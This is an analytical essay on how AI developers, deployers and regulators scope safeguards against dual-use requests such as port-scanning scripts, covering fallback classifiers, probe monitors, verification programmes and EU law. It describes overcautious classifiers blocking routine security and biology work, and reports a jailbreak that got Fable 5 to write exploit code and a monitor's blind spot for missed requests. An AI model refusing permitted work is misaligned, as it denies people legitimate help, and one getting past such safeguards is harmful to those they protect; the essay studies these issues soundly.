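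Some models gave unsafe answers even though they could recognise the danger. The researchers gave each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answers, and asked what kind of answer each prompt called for. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal. For such failures, a separate check on the finished answer might help more than further training in spotting risky prompts.

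These figures depend heavily on a few models. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and came first on the benchmark's measure of safe and helpful answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped filter the prompts, graded every answer and tied for second place. On dual-use prompts, Claude's harm scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 on a scale of 0 to 3, while a single human annotator typically differed from the others by 0.56. The large differences between kinds of answer are probably real, but small differences between models may not be.

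### Choosing one reply for everyone who might ask

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model to treat each reply as a policy, since honest and malicious people can send the same message. Claude is meant to imagine everyone who might plausibly send that message in a given context and choose the response that would work best overall.

As in the blocking rule, the answer then depends on what is at stake as well as on how many senders mean harm. According to the constitution, Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million could misuse them. It can help with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

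When a request states a purpose, the model has to imagine a different group of people sending it. Many people ask how to reset the password of an online bank account, and nearly all of them have forgotten their own. Hardly anyone who asks how to reset a grandmother's password in order to steal her money has an innocent reason. Claude should help with the first request and refuse the second, even though the instructions would be the same.

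Under this approach, the model doesn't have to accuse anyone, which may make its refusals less insulting. But the approach still requires a rough estimate of who sends a given message, and estimates from different language models vary widely. The mix of senders can also change in response to the policy. If one assistant answers a question that all its competitors refuse, people who want the answer for a bad reason will move to that assistant, and last month's data will give too low an estimate of the share of malicious users.

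A deployer can provide better information about who is likely to send a request. If a company states in its IT tool's system prompt that only the network team can log in, a request for a port script probably comes from an administrator at work. The constitution allows Claude more latitude on questions about a medicine's maximum dose when Claude has good evidence that the user is a doctor, but it also warns that people may pose as doctors to get around the model's limits.

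A deployer's instructions can also make the model stricter. An app for teenagers might tell it not to discuss medication doses at all. Anthropic wants Claude to examine instructions that unlock behavior more carefully than instructions that restrict it, which is sensible because a restriction based on a false claim does little harm.

The weak point is that almost anyone can become a deployer. An intruder can open an account with the developer, write a system prompt that describes the users as a network team, then send the request himself. Unless the developer knows who the deployer is, the prompt is no better evidence than the same claim in a user's message.

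### Sending whole subjects to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released publicly in June 2026, uses a cruder method for its most dangerous abilities. Separate classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Selected organisations can use the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos 5.

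Anthropic gave two reasons for covering such broad subjects. First, it had become less confident that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, because well-equipped attackers might seek help with ordinary-looking research. Second, the model had become better at real scientific work. For example, it could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill that is useful in gene therapy and potentially in designing a dangerous virus.

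In cybersecurity, the classifiers distinguish four groups of requests. Anthropic published the list after the launch:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Test break-ins, code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can check users better |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
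| Benign | Network administration, debugging, log analysis | Allow |

Anthropic explains that legitimate and harmful cases in the high-risk group differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier can't determine either from a conversation, so Fable 5 blocks the legitimate cases along with the harmful ones.

The port script falls between the last two groups. A request to list the open ports on office machines looks like network administration, while a scan of public addresses counts as low-risk dual use. Even if a classifier flags the request, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, can probably write the script, so the fallback withholds little from either an administrator or an intruder. It makes a difference only for tasks that Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't, such as finding flaws that other models miss.

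Unlike a refusal, this usually gives a user with a legitimate question a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Each false positive therefore harms users less, and under the blocking rule Anthropic can justify flagging requests that are less likely to be malicious. False positives can still be very disruptive in the middle of a long automated task. In Anthropic's own results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5 scored zero on any task in which the safeguards intervened.

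Falling back to an older model also protects people only while that model lacks the dangerous ability. Each new generation of models gives the developer a stronger candidate for the fallback, and someone has to decide whether it is still weak enough.

### A cheap check followed by a careful one

Running a large classifier on every message would be slow and expensive. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the two-stage check that Anthropic uses in Claude Opus 5. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model. The second model evaluates both the input and the output, and can trigger a fallback to Opus 4.8.

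If the probe wrongly flags 4% of harmless requests and the second model clears nine in ten of those, only 0.4% of harmless requests go to the weaker model. The second model is slower, but it has to check only a small share of the traffic. However, it never checks malicious requests that the probe misses, so the probe has to be set to flag even doubtful cases.

The check also covers files, search results and anything else the model reads. A file in a programmer's project might therefore trigger a fallback even when the programmer's question is harmless.

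Anthropic tested Fable 5's classifiers mainly against people trying to get round them. The most serious failure would be a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. According to Anthropic, outside testers found none in more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic hopes to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale, but it doesn't expect to prevent them completely.

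### The safety margin and the people inside it

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this the safety margin. If the margin is wide enough, the classifiers still block a harmful request that looks a little more innocent than usual, and a jailbreak that only just gets past them reaches material that wasn't very dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

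At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the security news outlet CSO that Fable 5 sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response as benign.

Both accounts can be true. If 4% of sessions belong to security staff and nearly all of those trigger a fallback, the average is about 4%, even though security staff have almost no access to the model's best abilities. The average also doesn't show how many flagged requests were malicious. Probably very few were, since malice is rare and the margin is wide by design.

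The margin was tested within days, when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of this, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

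Anthropic argues that the jailbreak reached only the safety margin. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the margin worked as intended, because the researchers got past the classifier without gaining anything new. The argument comes from the company whose safeguard failed, but outsiders can check it by giving the same task to other models.

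Although Anthropic said the reported technique wasn't a serious problem, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also inconveniences programmers by flagging more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Narrowing the blocked subjects

Biologists were worse off than programmers at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay the release for everyone by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

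Precision is difficult here because useful research often involves dangerous material. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Someone who wants to make a weapon can describe their work in much the same terms.

To narrow the classifier, Anthropic rewrote its rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked a range of experts for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The main changes up to September were:

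| 2026 | Change | Effect, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| July | New cybersecurity classifier | Blocks the reported jailbreak, flags more harmless coding |
| August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |

The improvement in biology mostly helped people with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. In late August, Anthropic confirmed that professional researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to its Opus models for now.

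The 60% figure in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* covers Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and compares the new safeguards with the previous ones on Fable 5, which may not be the ones used at launch. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that lets the model search for vulnerabilities. Permitting more requests reduces the number of interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Requests for test break-ins, exploit code and searches for flaws in compiled programs still go to an Opus model.

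By October, Anthropic was restricting its newer Opus models in a similar way. It described Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as its most capable cybersecurity model yet. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page from that month, all users can look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. In July, Anthropic had listed taking malware apart to see how it works as benign. Either the company changed what it counts as benign or its classifiers still struggle to distinguish studying malware from writing it. Security analysts now have to show who they are to avoid the interruptions.

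### What the verification programmes check

Anthropic and OpenAI offer their strongest cybersecurity abilities to selected users. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way for the companies to control these abilities while still selling them.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had a single level of access. Since October 2026 it has had three, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page sets out in detail:

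| Level | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test break-ins, exploit code | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

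The checks become stricter with each level. Individuals who want Defense Access show a government photo ID, describe their security work and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and states that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days.

A firm that applies for Red Team Access must also show that penetration testing is its real business, for example with a recognised testing accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. A company's internal team must provide proof of a wider security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

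Verification doesn't remove every limit. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and several other activities at all three levels, along with any request that states a malicious intent.

Anthropic developed a separate Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. It gives verified life scientists Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research and development, but keeps the limits in other fields, so a verified virologist can't use the model to write exploit code. By September the programme had enrolled only its first participants.

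These arrangements resemble Wybitul's more fine-grained proposal to verify users for separate categories of risky answers. His classifier would have to recognise what an answer is about, which is much easier than recognising why someone wants it. Anthropic's programmes adjust the safeguards for a whole field and a level of access. That is simpler to run, but someone verified for penetration testing gets help with many techniques that a particular job doesn't require.

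In both cases, the developer acquires something like the IT tool's record of permissions, but for users who start out as strangers.

### Identity without purpose

Verifying that users are security professionals makes malice less likely among the people who get access, but it doesn't show what any of them will do. A professional who passes every check can still use the model against a former client, and an honest one can lose control of their account.

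Anthropic mainly responds by continuing to monitor participants after approving them. The programme normally requires participants to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and the company can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Several weeks of activity reveal much more than a single request. For example, if a tester has permission to examine one bank and the logs show work on five others, Anthropic can ask the tester to explain.

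This reply is weaker for organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos, because they can also use the programme without data retention. For these customers, Anthropic is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the data on infrastructure they control. By default, the customer's own staff would carry out any human review. That may protect a company against a dishonest employee, but it would do little to prevent misuse by the company itself.

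The security requirements deal with stolen accounts. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and no longer allows long-lived keys. The higher levels also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. These measures protect accounts better than a password does, but the organisation itself attests that it meets them.

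The programmes could go further by checking the target as well as the tester. Applicants confirm that somebody approves each test in advance, but that is a promise made when they apply. The IT tool compares every scan with a list of addresses, so a dishonest tester can't simply choose another network. For each job, a verified firm could register the systems it has permission to test, and software could restrict the model to those systems when the model runs the test itself. This wouldn't work for a script that the tester runs elsewhere.

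### Legitimate users who don't qualify

Vetting favours people whose work is documented. A self-taught researcher, however skilled, can't get Red Team Access as an individual. A new testing firm without an accreditation or similar credential can't qualify until it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers.

Some organisations may not qualify even if their identity is clear. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it. A hospital in another country may face the same attackers as an American one with fewer tools against them.

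Axios sees this as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, since AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. The concern is reasonable even if every decision is fair, because a testing firm that waits months for approval may lose customers to an approved competitor, and the company that decides has its own commercial interests.

Anthropic has made the process easier. By December it aimed to decide on Defense Access within two days, though reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the planned two weeks. Applicants who qualify only for a lower level get that level while the review continues, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Everyone can still use the generally available models, which are adequate for patching known flaws but not for work that the classifiers block.

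Anthropic also lets some people benefit from the stronger models without using them directly. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 would be used in Claude Security, a product that searches a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. An approved security firm can also offer its customers a service that uses the model, if Anthropic approves the service too. The firm's staff operate the model, and customers receive a finished report without writing prompts or seeing the raw output.

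By December, Anthropic was also accepting applications for defensive products that customers can use but not direct. Such a product could check a small hospital's systems without the hospital having to go through verification. Anthropic still did not accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

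## How developers, deployers and regulators choose a scope

When a hospital buys a security product that runs on Claude, both Anthropic and the product's maker can limit what it does. They must decide who restricts what, and regulators increasingly decide part of this for them. Researchers disagree about how much the model itself can contribute.

### Whether a model can be safe on its own

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers can't prevent misuse by working on the model alone, because the harm an answer does usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask an employee to open an attachment, just as an ordinary work email might. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees it, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would also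 have to refuse to write legitimate ones.

An adversary who spreads disinformation may not need a model to write anything false. He can ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. They want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

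Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements against either don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They accept that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also gave intimate images made without consent as an example, but dropped it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured consented. They still think that refusing to generate any nude images is a worthwhile tradeoff, unlike refusing to write any emails. This weakens their general claim, because it means a model can sometimes prevent misuse without the missing context if a blanket refusal blocks little enough legitimate use.

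The port script fits their argument well, because a model can't tell from the request alone who owns the network. The owner can do more than a model can by closing unneeded ports, which helps against scripts from any source.

A request for help making a virus more contagious supports O'Keefe's view much better. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about pathogens was already online, that the hard part was the laboratory work, and that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping a terrorist. Anthropic accepted much of that restriction for a while when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which is reasonable if the possible harm is large enough. The point about online information is also weaker now, because newer models can help with real scientific work.

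Even so, a safeguard in one company's model can't be the only protection against such a request. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* proposes controls on the physical steps, such as DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and restricted materials, which work whether or not the attacker's model has safeguards. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* explains that anyone can use openly available weights without the surrounding software, so the safeguard has to be in the weights themselves, where further training can erode it.

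### Purpose in EU law

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models and of products that use them. Its terms differ from the usual technical ones. A "provider" is anyone who develops a model or system and supplies it, or puts it into service, under their own name. An airline that builds a booking assistant on another company's model is therefore the provider of that assistant. If the airline buys and uses a finished assistant, it is a "deployer".

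The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

Neither definition depends on what a particular user wants. An inspector can read the intended purpose in the provider's documents, and the provider can identify foreseeable misuse by considering what people are likely to try. For example, it is foreseeable that people will ask an airline's chatbot for code, because they already ask shopping bots for it. The definition of foreseeable misuse covers both curious programmers and intruders, so the provider doesn't need to tell them apart.

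The intended purpose also helps determine whether a system is "high-risk", which brings the heaviest duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses in areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. A tool that scans office machines probably isn't high-risk. Classification depends mostly on a system's purpose, so an assistant doesn't become high-risk just because an intruder could get a port-scanning script from it.

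A general-purpose model has no single use to classify, and its provider has separate duties. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, these include documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also manage systemic risks, such as misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Act therefore requires some model-level work on misuse, as O'Keefe would, and regulates particular uses separately.

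A deployer that retrains a model may also take on the model provider's duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* refers to Commission guidance of July 2025 on when this happens, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the main test. A modification creates a new model if it takes about a third of the computing power used to train the original. An airline that trains a model on a few thousand examples of off-scope requests stays far below that threshold.

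The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse stayed the same, but several dates moved:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| New prohibitions on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for the listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
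| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The new prohibitions treat purpose differently for providers and deployers. A provider may not offer a system intended to produce the forbidden material. It also may not offer a system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces that material without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer violates the prohibition only by using a system for the purpose of producing such material, so generating an image by accident does not violate it.

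A provider can therefore be at fault without wanting harm or knowing what any user wants. This division is sensible because a provider can test what its system produces, while investigators can look for a deployer's purpose in records and in how the deployer used the images. The regulation also addresses the fact that Narayanan and Kapoor's reader said was missing. If a system is meant to produce intimate images, its safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. The provider then has a record to check, just as the company's internal IT tool has an address list.

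### Who is responsible when the purpose changes

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical employer that uses a general assistant, Microsoft's Copilot, to screen job applicants after Microsoft has forbidden that use. By changing the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the Act. A lawyer quoted in the article calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because a company might not notice that it has become a provider.

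The same could happen with the IT tool. Suppose the company bought it from a supplier, and a manager later uses it to rank employees for promotion by how they handle support tickets. The model and the software are unchanged, and every request may look harmless, but the tool now affects people's careers. A filter for malicious requests wouldn't detect this change. The company would need a record of the tool's intended purpose and someone to compare that purpose with how people use the tool.

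Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The 2026 amendments also made breaches of these duties punishable by fines. The duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 is one of the high-risk rules, so it applies only from the later dates in the table.

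That exemption gives suppliers a reason to forbid high-risk uses even if they expect customers to try them. But the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026, and the law firm Freshfields reports that merely excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough to avoid the classification. According to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, the stated purpose also has to be consistent across all of a provider's materials. A supplier whose contract forbids screening job applicants could therefore still have its system classified as high-risk if its advertisements show a recruiter using it that way.

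The broader a product is, the less its stated purpose helps in choosing a scope for safeguards. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern. A stated purpose such as "answers questions and completes tasks" would cover both a port scan and a review of job applicants.

US medical device law has a similar difficulty. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that use from labelling, advertising and other evidence of the maker's intent. This works well for an app sold to detect skin cancer in photographs. A general assistant might give the same opinion on the same photograph, with the same risk to the patient if it is wrong, but its developer can say that it offers help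 with writing and research. The AI Act at least has separate duties for the model in such a case, while US device law applies only if the product is a device.

### What to establish about a setting

A statement of purpose gives little evidence of whether the safeguards work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on managing the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", broad models that could seriously help with tasks such as making weapons or attacking computer systems. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues comment on the first public draft and recommend that developers of the most capable models prepare a safety case before deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a specific deployment context.

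For the IT tool, the central claim might be that no employee can use it to scan a machine the company doesn't own. The evidence, which anyone who doubts the claim could ask to see, would include the code for the address check, tests with forbidden addresses and the date of the list's last update. The case would also include its assumptions, such as that the company still owns every office on the list.

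A safety case for port scripts from a general assistant would have to be different, since the developer can't list the networks or the users. The developer might argue instead that the assistant adds little to what intruders can already do. Narayanan and Kapoor call this added danger the marginal risk and recommend measuring it against existing models and other technology. The argument is plausible for a simple port script but would be much weaker for an agent that finds an open port, breaks in, copies the files and hides its traces.

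Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to build such complete attacks as an early warning of what adversaries will soon be able to do. They doubt developers will do this well, because a developer that succeeds has to admit it is releasing a model people can use for hacking, so they prefer outside testers. A deployer choosing safeguards also has reason to ask who tested the model and whether the test covered a whole attack or only single questions.

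Schuett and colleagues also advise against deciding on deployment by comparing an estimated risk with a fixed limit on the probability and severity of harm. They prefer to allow other thresholds too, such as a level of capability that calls for certain safeguards. This seems right for malicious requests, because language models disagree widely about users' intent. A developer can test whether a model writes working exploits, but can only guess how many future users will want one for a crime.

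They also recommend letting developers of less capable models follow a lighter version of the guidance. They want foundation model developers to take extra steps to manage risks from companies that build on their models, and they want those companies to consider following the guidance where it fits. NIST, they add, should explain how to monitor agents after deployment, since an agent can pursue a complex goal with few explicit instructions. A monitor that checks only the user's messages would miss most of what such an agent does.

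### One safeguard for everyone or one for each product

A general safeguard takes a lot of work to build, but it will usually take less work per product than a use-case-specific one if enough products share it. As a hypothetical example, suppose 40 people each work 220 days a year to maintain a general safeguard for a model that 2,000 products use. That is 8,800 days of work a year, or 4.4 days per product. A use-case-specific safeguard might take 15 days to specify and test, plus 10 days a year to update. If all 2,000 deployers built their own, they would spend 50,000 days in the first year, almost six times as much.

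The scoped safeguard can still save as much work as it requires by avoiding false positives. If an employee loses ten minutes to each wrongly refused request, the IT tool's safeguard makes up for its 25 days of work once it prevents 1,200 such refusals. In later years, 480 are enough. A busy network team might easily reach that number, but a company that scans its machines twice a year would do better to use ordinary scanning software instead of the assistant. This assumes that the developer lets the deployer relax the general safeguard. Otherwise the company bears the burden of both safeguards and still gets the false positives.

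When the developer changes a general safeguard, both improvements and mistakes reach every product at once. After the July update to Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, for example, programmers everywhere had more harmless requests flagged. An error in an airline's topic filter affects only that airline. However, the developer has a team watching for new attacks, while a small deployer may not look at its filter again until a customer complains.

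Refusing off-scope work has a downside that isn't counted in a safeguard's budget. The airline loses little when its assistant declines to write a recipe. But if the IT tool refuses everything except scans, employees who want help with a report will probably use a public assistant instead, perhaps giving it confidential files. The restriction may then make the tool safer while putting the company's data at greater risk. The company could avoid this by permitting general writing help in the tool and applying the address check only to scans.

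### When a refused user goes elsewhere

Refusing an intruder prevents harm only if he can't get the same help from another product. Let h be the harm he does with the answer and d the probability that he finds equivalent help after a refusal. The harm that a refusal prevents is then:

H = h × (1 − d)

This is the H in the blocking rule. If h is 20 times the harm of refusing a legitimate user, and nine in ten intruders can find the script elsewhere, the share of malicious senders above which the rule blocks a request rises from about 4.8% to about 33%. For a catastrophic request, where h is a million times that harm, the same change raises the threshold only from one in a million to one in 100,000. A developer may therefore have good reason to keep refusing catastrophic requests even if most attackers have alternatives, but the reason to refuse port scripts largely disappears.

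If ten developers each answer a dangerous question because the other nine do, all ten supply the answer, even though a joint refusal might have prevented real harm. A developer acting alone can do little about this, but a regulator can set a minimum standard for all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would cover companies that run open models for customers, but not people who run them on their own computers.

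Narayanan and Kapoor argue that monitoring is easier than judging each request because an account may have made hundreds of them. An analyst can also work backwards from an attack that has happened. A single request for a port-scanning script reveals very little, but the evidence of malicious intent is much stronger if the same account then asked for a way past a particular firewall and its target reported a break-in the next day. Monitoring comes too late for the first victim. That may be acceptable for ordinary dual-use requests if the alternative is to refuse every administrator who makes them, though Narayanan and Kapoor noted that developers had published too little to show how well monitoring works.

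### Choosing safeguards for the three port scans

The following procedure combines legal, technical and policy sources, none of which prescribes it in this form. It starts with the severity of the harm, because a request that risks catastrophic harm should get much the same treatment in every product unless the developer has verified the user. For less severe harms, the choice of scope depends on how many legitimate uses the product serves, which facts it can check, how much harm a refusal would do, and where else a refused person can go for help.

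| | General assistant | Booking assistant | IT tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Limited, since a scan is an early step | The same | Higher, since a scan from inside reveals more machines |
| Legitimate uses | Very many | None for port scans | Few, but central to the job |
| Checkable facts | Hardly any | The subject of the request | Login, permissions and addresses |
| Cost of refusal | An administrator's time, perhaps a lost customer | Almost nothing | Delayed security work |
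| Alternatives | Other assistants and free tools | A general assistant | Other scanning software, which the company may be able to block |
| Main safeguard | Answer unless the user states a harmful aim, and monitor accounts | Decline as off-scope | Run only permitted scans |

The developer of the general assistant should let it write the script. Refusing would burden many administrators and barely delay an intruder. The assistant should still decline if the user mentions a former employer's network, and staff can review accounts whose requests together amount to an attack.

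The answer changes if the assistant runs the scan itself. The developer's own computers would be probing somebody's network, and the developer could check who controls it. The developer could ask the user to place a short code on the network, much as web services confirm who controls a domain, and scan only after finding it. This would exclude some legitimate testers who can't change their client's systems. The developer could offer them verified access or give them the script to run themselves.

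The airline needs less, because a topic filter can decline requests for port scans and the assistant should have no tool that could run one. The airline should focus on malicious requests within the assistant's scope, such as requests to change other people's bookings.

At the company, the address check and the permission record provide most of the protection if the tool returns results rather than scripts. The company can also guard against an employee who plans to steal data by limiting each account to the machines its owner maintains and having someone review unusual series of scans. It could ask whether an employee needs the full list of open ports or only a warning when a new one appears.

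A scope may need to change when the product does. If the airline adds help with the Wi-Fi on its planes, a passenger may have a good reason to ask which ports are blocked, and a filter that declines every question about networks would refuse real customers. The airline would have to rewrite the scope, collect new test questions and decide what the assistant may do about a faulty connection. It could let the assistant read the status of the plane's own equipment and give fixed instructions for reconnecting, while still declining requests for port scripts.
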